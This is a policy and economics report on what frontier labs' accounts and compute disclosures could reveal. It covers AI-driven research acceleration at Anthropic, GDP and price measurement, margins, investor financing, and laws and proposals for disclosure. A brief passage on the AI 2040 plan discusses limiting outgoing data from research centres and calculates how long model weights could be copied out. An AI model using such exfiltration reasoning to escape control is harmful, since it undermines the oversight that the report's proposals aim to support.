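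Data on compute and staffing helped test other explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's public accounts offer some support for this view, because its total compute spending kept growing at about the same fourfold rate in 2026. If each fourfold increase in compute brings a similar gain in capability, steady growth in compute should produce steady progress.

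But research compute can grow faster even when the total is steady, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to this. Research compute includes experiments as well as training runs, so METR could be right about training compute even if experiments contributed a lot. The disagreement may also be partly about timing, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Quarterly figures that separated compute for experiments, final training runs and serving customers would make it much easier to judge how much of the acceleration could be due to AI rather than to more compute.

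In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration. This is only weak evidence against a very low elasticity, because in Harbor's example doubling research labour had nearly the same effect whether the elasticity was 0.5 or 2.

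Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

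### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warns investors about a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The warning appears in the risk factors of its S-1, which cover what could go wrong for the company. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate.

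Under the policy, Anthropic has to compare the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or compute, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more if it continues. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, since compute or something else could still hold back progress.

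Anthropic changed its warning twice in just over two weeks.

| Filing, 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, but had not found that any current model exceeded it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

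The 2 November version was based on internal estimates and expectations for future models. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic was still assessing the data then. The company also had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

On 10 November, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models. The removal didn't mean that the company had found a model that exceeded the threshold. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The policy allows Anthropic to act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

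The determination gives outsiders information that the accounts could not. Accounts record past spending, so even a perfect breakdown would not show what a lab expects from unfinished models. Revenue would not show what a lab can do with models it keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to sell, and that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. The determination also includes Anthropic's judgement about whether AI, rather than extra staff or compute, caused the faster progress.

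However, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its incentives are also mixed. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, so some investors may have welcomed the news. But meeting the threshold brings extra security and safety work, and misleading investors can lead to lawsuits.

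The evidence from the summer put the acceleration very close to the twofold threshold. Anthropic's August risk report said it was less than twofold, and Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Fuller lab accounts could not show whether the factor was 1.97 or 2.

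Lab accounts would be more useful for checking Anthropic's expectation as new results arrive. If AI is doing more of the research, the company should be able to keep up the faster pace without a matching increase in research staff or in compute for experiments and training runs. Anthropic's quarterly reports will include total compute spending, but outsiders would also need to know how much of it goes to research and how many research staff the company has.

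## What would economists learn about output, prices and competition?

How labs split their compute between research and serving customers also matters for measuring the whole economy, because national accounts treat research as investment and the cost of serving customers as a running expense. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr urges economists to make some easy contributions, including working out which data from frontier labs would be most informative.

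### How GDP records a lab

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces for final use. A payment for ChatGPT counts as consumption in US GDP if it comes from an American household, and as an export if it comes from a foreign customer. Statisticians treat an American law firm's payment for Claude as an intermediate input and don't count it separately, because the firm's own fees already cover it. Businesses account for 80% of Anthropic's sales, according to PitchBook (2026), so most of what the company sells in the United States appears in GDP only as part of other companies' products.

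Imported servers add almost nothing to GDP when they arrive. Statisticians count the purchase as investment but subtract the same amount as an import, because another country made the goods. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that the two effects were about equal in the United States in the third quarter of 2026.

Economists also have to infer AI's contribution to growth from broader categories of investment and trade, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains, and their estimates for 2025 differ widely. According to Gizmodo, the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information equipment and software. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment, while Goldman Sachs' chief economist put AI's contribution for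 the year at "basically zero". These estimates cover different periods and kinds of equipment, and the higher ones probably don't subtract all the imports. Disclosures by labs could do little to resolve these differences, because cloud companies and chip makers have better records of where the hardware came from.

Labs' own records matter more for measuring the value of models, because statisticians usually value research that a company does for itself at what it cost. The international rules behind most countries' GDP date from 2008. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* explains that these rules count software and research as assets but don't mention AI, though a 2025 update does.

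Harbor, the invented lab, spends $9 billion on research, of which $8 billion goes to compute and $1 billion to researchers. Its contribution to GDP is the value of what it produces minus what it buys from other companies.

| Harbor's year | Research counted as investment | Research counted as a running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Research for its own use | $9 billion | – |
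| Chip time rented from others | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Contribution to GDP | $9 billion | $0 |

The table doesn't subtract staff pay or the wear on Harbor's own chips, because both are part of a company's contribution to GDP. Harbor's contribution is $9 billion under the current rules. If Harbor relabelled $2 billion of its serving compute as research, the figure would rise to $11 billion without any change in what it produced.

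American statisticians take research spending from government surveys. One of these first included a question about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 companies reported some, but the question has not appeared consistently since. The US accounts distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but have no category for AI alone, according to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026). The three work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, and suggest using company filings to separate AI from other products, since new government surveys would take many years. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year.

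Free use is harder to record in the national accounts. In *Making AI Count*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) estimate that only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for it in spring 2025. The accounts show no household consumption for users who don't pay. One solution is to count the cost of providing the free service. For OpenAI in 2025, that would add up to $3.5 billion, the part of its inference bill that did not go to serving paying users. Statisticians would need this figure from every lab, broken down by country.

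### The "AI GDP" estimate

A staff paper published by the Bank of Canada tries to measure AI output without waiting for the labs. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, cover the United States from 2023 to 2025. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but wrote the paper in an academic role.) They build their estimate in four steps:

1. They start from the electricity used by AI data centres and calculate how many hours each type of chip ran.
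2. They price those hours at rental rates, which gives $37 billion of compute in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assign half of the compute to research and half to inference.
4. They adjust for quality. A given level of AI performance becomes 94% cheaper each year in their price index, and better methods make research compute roughly three times as productive.

By this measure, inference output grew about 39-fold a year and research output about ninefold. Together they grew about 24-fold, while spending on compute grew only 2.4-fold.

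Korinek and McKelvey get from output to "AI GDP" by imagining that all data centres and AI research labs sit on an island that trades with the human economy. The island exports AI services, invests in models, and imports electricity and human labour. It also imports chips, but these are added to GDP as investment and subtracted as imports, so they cancel out.

| The AI island in 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
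| Research and new models | $110 billion |
| AI services | $164 billion |
| Electricity | −$12 billion |
| Human labour | −$11 billion |
| AI GDP | $251 billion |

AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold a year in current prices and about 27-fold after adjusting for quality. The adjusted figure puts 2025's output at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, roughly the size of the US economy. At those prices, customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of the AI they used in 2025, so the figure doesn't mean that AI produced as much as everyone in the country. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final products, they would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They present this as an upper limit, because good benchmark scores may not translate into useful work.

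Several of their inputs are rough assumptions that labs could replace with records.

| Input | Assumption | Record that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | Half research, half inference | Chip-hours by use |
| Price of chip time | Lowest contract rate found for each chip, constant over time | Prices the labs paid |
| Revenue from AI services | 1.5 times the cost of inference compute | Revenue and serving costs |
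| Staff who build and run services | 10% of the cost of inference compute | Payroll by type of work |
| Growth in response length | 2.2-fold a year, from benchmark questions | Tokens per customer task |

The division of compute has a fairly small effect on estimated output growth. If inference took 40% of the total, as outside estimates suggest for Anthropic in 2025, quality-adjusted output would have grown about 21-fold that year instead of 24-fold.

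The price of chip time could matter more. If the paper's compute figure for 2025 is an average over the year, its $219 billion valuation implies a price of about $2.34 per H100-equivalent hour. At the long-term rents of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour that Epoch AI cites, the same compute would be worth $122 billion to $150 billion.

The paper's assumption that revenue is 1.5 times inference spending was reasonable for 2025, when OpenAI's ratio was 1.6, but it soon became outdated. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times its cost of revenue. The paper's $164 billion figure for AI services is also an estimate of their value rather than of actual sales. It is about nine times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, partly because it includes free services and other companies' AI.

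More accurate figures would help governments plan. Korinek and McKelvey argue that a finance ministry relying on conventional statistics could miss the risk that AI reduces revenue from taxes on wages. It also couldn't tell how much a tax on compute or AI services would raise.

### From tokens to a price index

Revenue growth understates output growth when prices fall. If a lab's revenue doubles while its prices halve, customers are getting four times as much. Statisticians therefore divide revenue by a price index, but AI has no natural unit to price. Labs charge by the token, and a token from one model may be worth far more than one from another.

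Suppose a lab sells a basic model and an advanced one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model: tokens sold | 900 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Basic model: price per million tokens | $2 | $1 |
| Advanced model: tokens sold | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Advanced model: price per million tokens | $20 | $10 |
| Total revenue | $3.8 billion | $11 billion |
| Revenue per million tokens | $3.80 | $5.50 |

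Both prices halved, but revenue per token rose 45% because customers moved to the more expensive model. An economist who saw only total tokens and total revenue would conclude that AI had become more expensive. With figures for each model, the economist would see the price cuts and find that output grew 5.8-fold, twice as fast as revenue.

That calculation still assumes that a token from each model is worth the same in both years. Suppose the advanced model used 50,000 tokens per attempt at a task in the first year and succeeded half the time. In the second year it uses 100,000 tokens, because it reasons for longer, and succeeds 80% of the time. The price of a completed task is

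price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

The advanced model's price per completed task falls from $2.00 to $1.25. If the basic model still uses 50,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, its price per completed task falls from 25 cents to 12.5 cents.

The economist can now compare the cost of the same set of tasks in both years. The tasks that customers completed in the first year cost $3.8 billion then and would cost $2.15 billion at the second year's prices, a ratio of 0.57. Those completed in the second year cost $11 billion and would have cost $18 billion at the first year's prices, a ratio of 0.61. A Fisher index, the type that US statisticians use for GDP, multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root:

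√(0.566 × 0.611) = 0.588.

Prices therefore fell 41%, and output grew 4.9-fold. The lab sold only twice as many tokens.

Korinek and McKelvey's index for AI services is similar. It uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and follows the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark performance. Token prices within a tier fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Because responses became 2.2 times as long each year, the effective price fell about 94%, or 16-fold. Without adjusting for length, they would have estimated that inference output grew about 85-fold a year instead of 39-fold.

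Many customers probably saw much smaller savings. A company that keeps using Claude gets no benefit when a rival offers similar performance for less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) notes that marketplaces like OpenRouter tend to attract sophisticated, heavy users. Cheap open models have recently gained a lot of market share there, but much less among businesses in general.

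A 94% annual fall means that the price of a given level of performance halves every quarter. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026 reduced its revenue by only about 3%. Both figures can be correct because customers can get a better model for a similar price. Together, they mean that the index depends almost entirely on how much the improvement is worth. If the effective price had fallen 80% a year instead of 94%, inference output would have grown about 12-fold.

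Labs could improve the index by publishing each model's revenue and token volumes, with input and output tokens separate, and the typical number of tokens per task. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the figures would also need a common unit, as Strauss and O'Reilly propose. But labs often can't tell whether a customer's task succeeded, let alone what the result was worth.

Better price data could change how economists interpret inflation. Carollo and colleagues found that rising prices for memory chips and software had raised overall US inflation. Part of the rise in software prices may reflect new AI features. Statisticians should count any part of the increase that pays for a better product as extra output instead of inflation.

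### Margins and market power

Economists look for market power by comparing a company's price with the cost of serving one more customer. In a competitive market, rivals should push the price down towards that cost. A lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of providing its services, is a rough substitute for this comparison.

Outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's margin varied widely before its filing. DeLong relays an estimate that the margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. PitchBook calculated about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. It may have treated all compute as a cost of serving customers, since doing so with the revenue and compute figures then in circulation gives almost the same result. Anthropic's accounts showed 85% for the first half of 2026.

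Economists would need to adjust even the filed figure before comparing it with other labs' margins. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales as a marketing cost, which is not subtracted in calculating the margin. Those sales make up more than 40% of revenue. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of them, Anthropic's margin after their fees would be at most about 77%. OpenAI's margin over inference costs in 2025 was 39% including free users and 66% without them.

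A lab can have a high margin without having market power. Harbor keeps 60% of its revenue after paying for inference and still loses $4 billion, because it also pays for research. Prices may also be high because computing is scarce. When Anthropic rents chips short-term at high prices to meet demand, serving one more customer costs well above the average cost in its accounts.

Changes in margin over time are more informative. Suppose Harbor charges $10 for work that costs it $4, and better software reduces the cost to $2. If rivals make the same improvement and compete for customers, the price should fall too. If Harbor can still charge $10, its margin rises from 60% to 80%. The apparent rise in Anthropic's margin would fit the second case, but the estimates use different definitions, and a chip shortage could have had the same effect. Quarterly margins for each model, along with the number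 of customers who switched to a rival after a price change, would be much stronger evidence.

### Money that returns to investors

Some labs buy computing from their own investors. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later if Anthropic met certain milestones. In return, according to InterCapital, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Fortune (2026) also lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers.

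These arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is. Amazon's investment helps pay Anthropic's cloud bill, and Amazon counts those payments as revenue. If Anthropic's valuation rises as a result, Amazon can also record a gain on its shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its stake in Anthropic.

The lab's losses limit how much of its rent can be circular, meaning paid with money the cloud company itself invested. Suppose one cloud company covers Harbor's whole $4 billion loss and also receives the $10 billion Harbor pays in rent. At most $4 billion of that rent can have come from the cloud company's investment, so customers must have paid for at least $6 billion.

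By this test, Anthropic's current spending looks fairly sound. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so it didn't need investors' money to cover its running costs. Amazon's investments could pay for at most a third of the $100 billion commitment, even if Anthropic met every milestone. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, more than it paid Microsoft that year, so investors' money may have covered all of those payments.

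The test would fail if much of a lab's revenue also came from its investors. The cloud companies that resell Claude may also use it themselves. Anthropic would have to show how much each partner bought for its own use, resold, kept in fees and charged for computing.

Competition authorities could use the same figures to see whether a cloud company charges a lab it has invested in less than it charges that lab's rivals. They would also want to know how easily labs can change suppliers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the October filing, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Such contracts may be necessary to get data centres built, but they make it harder for Anthropic to change suppliers and can leave less capacity for smaller labs.

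### What happens at the customers

A lab's accounts show what customers paid for AI but not what they gained from it. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a law firm that bills by the hour and uses AI to draft contracts in minutes rather than hours. The firm may earn less, and measured output may fall, even though its clients get equally good service. A lab also can't tell whether the firm then hires fewer junior lawyers or takes on more work.

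Carollo and colleagues found that AI had small and mixed effects on American employment by mid-2026, with some evidence that it affected people early in their careers. Its effects on productivity also seemed small, and the recent rise in US productivity growth probably began for other reasons. Government surveys still offer little detail. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but neither included a question about how much firms spent on it.

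Labs already share some data on how people use their models. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude conversations by the kind of work they involve, and OpenAI has published research on what people ask ChatGPT to do. The data can show which occupations are adopting AI, but not how much time people saved or whether employers changed their hiring.

Coyle and Poquiz want AI suppliers to give statistical agencies data on types of use, and suggest partnerships that would protect users' privacy. They also want agencies to collect data on what firms buy and how workers spend their time. If labs reported sales by industry and region, an agency could compare them with its own records of output and employment. It would still have to separate the effects of AI from other differences between firms, since the firms that buy the most AI may already have been growing faster.

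## Which figures does the law require, and what more has been proposed?

The law does not require labs to publish their sales by industry or how they divide their compute between research and customers, which government statisticians might want to know. The main laws in force were written for investors and safety regulators.

| Law | Figures it requires | Who receives them | Does the public see them? |
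|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Company accounts, spending commitments, important contracts | The SEC and investors | Yes, except confidential contract terms |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, training time and energy use of each model | EU and national regulators, on request | No |
| California's SB 53 | None, but compute and revenue decide which labs it covers | – | No |

### Accounts of listed companies

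A company with shares listed in the United States files audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. Accounting standards require separate results for each business unit that top managers track to run the company. Alphabet doesn't treat its general AI research as such a unit, so it can report the cost together with other corporate expenses. The standards also require a total for research and development, but that total combines compute costs with researchers' pay.

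Disclosure will improve slightly for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, because a new standard will make listed companies show staff pay and depreciation separately within their main expense lines. Anthropic's accounts for 2027, due in early 2028, should show how much of its research expense went on pay. Most of the rest will be compute, so outsiders could estimate the capital share of its research spending much more closely than the current range of 67% to 92%.

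Companies also have to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. Strauss and O'Reilly think this rule already covers Anthropic's contracts for computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Filing them wouldn't necessarily reveal the prices, because a company can black out terms that it keeps confidential and that aren't important to investors.

The SEC can ask a company for more information while it reviews a share offering. The answers can stay private unless the SEC makes the company add them to its filing. In an article on 3 November, Strauss and O'Reilly urged the SEC to request the figures missing from Anthropic's filing. Anthropic's shares began trading 16 days later. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after an offering takes effect to release its review letters, so in early December the public could not yet tell whether the SEC had asked about tokens.

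### Training compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the figure Ritchie and colleagues want, the compute behind each model. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. They must give it on request to the EU's AI Office or a national authority, and those bodies must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on a model are also entitled to some documentation, but not to the compute figure.

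A voluntary Code of Practice explains what the documentation should contain, including information about computational resources. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, turns the Code's requirements into a checklist for judging how well developers document their models. Public buyers could use a checklist like this to ask for figures that the Act lets developers withhold from the public.

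The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of such models. The public could infer from the list that a model was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not how much more. Harbor, the invented lab, used up to 36 times that amount for its final training runs.

### California's thresholds

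California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to labs' safety policies. The act applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its stricter duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

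A revenue threshold can miss a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, so if the law had already applied, the company would have been exempt from the stricter duties in 2025, even though its revenue rose to $4.6 billion that year.

Outsiders often can't check whether a lab has crossed the compute threshold either. An analyst who knew only that Harbor had spent $500 million on final runs would estimate that the runs used between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold falls inside that range, and the analyst would still have to divide the money between several models.

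Large developers also have to send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that reports of this kind cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The amount of compute that a lab's own research agents use would fit under usage, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report it.

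### The 2023 order and its repeal

For a little over a year, the US government was entitled to much better figures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies with large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

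A cluster counted as large if it could do 10²⁰ operations a second. The order didn't specify the number format, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100 chips at 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16-bit speed.

Only the government would have seen the reports. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting them every quarter, but it never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The policy database AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* page now lists the order as defunct. Trump signed a new order in June 2026, but it relies mainly on a voluntary review of models before release.

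If the old reporting requirement were still in force, officials would know the size of clusters that Epoch AI has to estimate. They could then have nearly determined how much compute xAI had at the end of 2025, before it shared its chips. The figures would have helped much less with Google DeepMind, because a cluster's total doesn't show which part of Google uses it.

### The White House accord and bills in Congress

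Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

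None of the accord's four layers calls for figures on compute, revenue or training costs. The outside auditors are to assess whether safety controls work as intended, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord also has no legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes its standards as voluntary, though the signatories left open turning them into law.

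Current bills in Congress would bring more reporting, but mostly about risks. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a US policy research group, describes three of them:

- The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models that labs use internally. Labs would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend incident reports to unreleased models, including those able to speed up AI research substantially.
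- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers or violations of the law.

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, officials might learn that a model could automate much of a lab's research, but not how much compute the lab had given it. None of the reporting duties that IFP describes would require a lab to disclose its research budget, its revenue or the cost of a model.

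### What labs disclose voluntarily

The best measure of what labs publish about compute without a legal duty is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly comparison run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Nine of the questions concern compute:

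- the compute used for the final training run
- the compute used for all development, including experiments
- how long the final run took
- the number and type of chips
- who supplied the computing
- the energy, carbon emissions and water involved (three questions)
- how the company divided compute among its teams

| Score on the compute questions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
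| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The average was 26%, but it falls to 12% without IBM and Writer. The other companies earned most of their points for naming their compute supplier. Wan and colleagues scored fairly generously, letting a company that lacked a figure earn the point by naming the supplier that had it. They found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it.

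IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM reported a total of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, with $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Writer reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development.

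The final run thus took about 20% of IBM's total and 80% of Writer's. Such different shares are another reason not to estimate a model's full cost by applying a standard multiple to its final run. Both models cost far less than a frontier model, so IBM and Writer probably had less to lose by publishing the figures. Their perfect scores show that a company can collect this information, but OpenAI may still be unwilling to release it.

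Average scores across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stricter questions may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 were new. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs published its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but a year later it published no figure for its flagship model.

Anthropic has since published its accounts and a snapshot of how it allocates compute. Neither gives the compute used to train a particular model, so Anthropic would still not earn the points for the final training run or for development as a whole.

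### Six proposals

The mildest proposal relies on scientific custom. *Please Report Your Compute*, by Jaime Sevilla and co-authors, asks researchers to state the total FLOP of the final training run whenever they publish a paper about a model. It found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated their compute unambiguously. It says that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous, but accepts that those are harder to count.

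According to the article, a developer can calculate the total either by counting the operations that the model's design requires, which is usually more accurate, or by multiplying the chips' speed by the training time. The article also calls for common AI software to include a reliable counter, because existing tools sometimes count too many operations or too few. The figures would help other researchers repeat experiments, compare methods and forecast new capabilities. But a custom of reporting them in papers has little effect on a lab that no longer publishes detailed papers.

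A much more demanding proposal is for each lab to publish an audited total of its compute spending every day, divided between training and inference. This is meant to give rival labs and the public an early warning. A lab close to building an AI that could outdo people at most work might suddenly put every available chip into pulling further ahead, and the surge would show in the daily totals. Executives who deliberately understated the figures could face criminal penalties.

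The total alone could miss this kind of surge. Harbor spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $4 billion on inference. If it stopped serving customers and used all its chips for research, its research compute would rise by 50% while its total stayed the same. How a lab divides its compute therefore matters more than the total, but it is harder to verify, since a cloud company's bill shows how many chips the lab rented but not what the lab used them for. The reports should also give chip-hours. Otherwise, a lab that had to pay higher rents for chips, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, would seem to be doing more computing than it was.

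Strauss and O'Reilly model their proposal on the disclosure rules for oil and gas companies, which must tell investors how much they produce, their average price and their average production cost. Labs would report the number of tokens they process for customers, the revenue and cost per token, and how much of their contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use. They would also report how much they pay each large cloud partner and how much they earn through it. Existing SEC rules could largely cover the partner payments, but the token figures would need a new industry standard.

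Suppose Harbor earned its $10 billion of revenue by processing 4 quadrillion tokens, at a price of $2.50 per million and an inference cost of $1.00 per million. The next year it processes 8 quadrillion tokens, at a price of $1.50 per million and a cost of 80 cents. Its revenue rises to $12 billion, but revenue minus inference costs falls from $6.0 billion to $5.6 billion. Ordinary accounts could show both changes. Token figures would also show that they happened because usage doubled while the price per token fell 40% and the cost per token fell 20%.

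Strauss and O'Reilly think good disclosure is especially important at Anthropic because ordinary shareholders have little say in running it. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust chooses four of the seven directors.

**Large private companies.** Neither the SEC's current rules nor a token standard would make a lab that stays private disclose its finances. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, the newsletter writer dornamoini proposes requiring such labs to file the same annual and quarterly reports as listed companies, without having to sell shares to the public. The aim is to give the public basic information about companies that much of the economy depends on.

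US law requires these reports from some private companies, depending mainly on how many shareholders they have. The threshold was originally 500 shareholders and $1 million in assets. In 2012, Congress raised it to $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Most employees who own shares don't count toward the shareholder limits. A lab with 200 large investors and a valuation of $500 billion could therefore avoid filing them.

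The proposal would add triggers such as valuation, revenue, capital raised or number of employees. Unlike a revenue trigger, a valuation trigger would catch a lab that spent billions on research before it had a product. The article presents the change as an adjustment that needs no new statute. That seems optimistic, since the shareholder thresholds are written into the statute and Congress had to pass a law to change them in 2012.

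**Research automation.** IFP wants labs to publish much of what outsiders need to judge how far AI is taking over AI research. The list includes:

- compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and customers
- changes in the number of research staff and in their use of AI
- compute for experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people
- the contributions of compute, data and better methods to progress
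- the gap in ability between a lab's internal models and its public ones

This goes well beyond the cost-based metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, but IFP doesn't want to make it compulsory. It would limit legal duties to risk management and incidents, and hopes that employees and industry bodies will persuade labs to share the rest. It cites two precedents: the details OpenAI published about GPT-3 in 2020, and Google's 2022 work on how training compute and data affect performance.

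The Transparency Index gives little reason to expect this to work. IFP names the Frontier Model Forum as one body that could promote the new custom, but the five Forum members in the 2025 Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) together earned 4 of the 45 points available on compute.

**Open research.** The AI 2040 plan is the most radical of the six. The United States and China would agree to limit the pace of AI development, and under that agreement the public could see almost all frontier research as it happened, including code, methods, experiments and training runs. The weights, which are the learned numbers that make a model work, would stay secret, as would some training data.

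The plan would separate research data centres from those that serve customers, and place American and Chinese inspectors at the research centres. Anyone could pay for computing time in a research centre and study the latest models. To make it harder to smuggle out a model's weights, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. The limit alone would only slow a thief down, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in about 12 days if nobody else used the connection.

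The plan's main aim is to help governments and companies make better decisions by letting independent experts check labs' safety claims. The plan would also make it harder for a company or government to misuse advanced AI unnoticed.

| Proposal | Figures | Who sees them | How often | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Please Report Your Compute* | FLOP of the final training run | Public | With each paper | Better science and forecasts |
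| Daily compute totals | Spending on training and inference | Public | Every day | Warning of a sudden surge |
| Strauss and O'Reilly | Tokens, revenue and cost per token, capacity, partner payments | Investors and public | With SEC filings | Judging whether compute will pay off |
| dornamoini | Standard accounts, contracts and governance | Public | Every quarter and year | Opening the books of large private labs |
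| IFP | Compute by use, research staff, sources of progress | Mostly public | Not specified | Tracking research automation |
| AI 2040 plan | Almost all research records | Public | Immediately | Better regulation and oversight |

### Public or confidential

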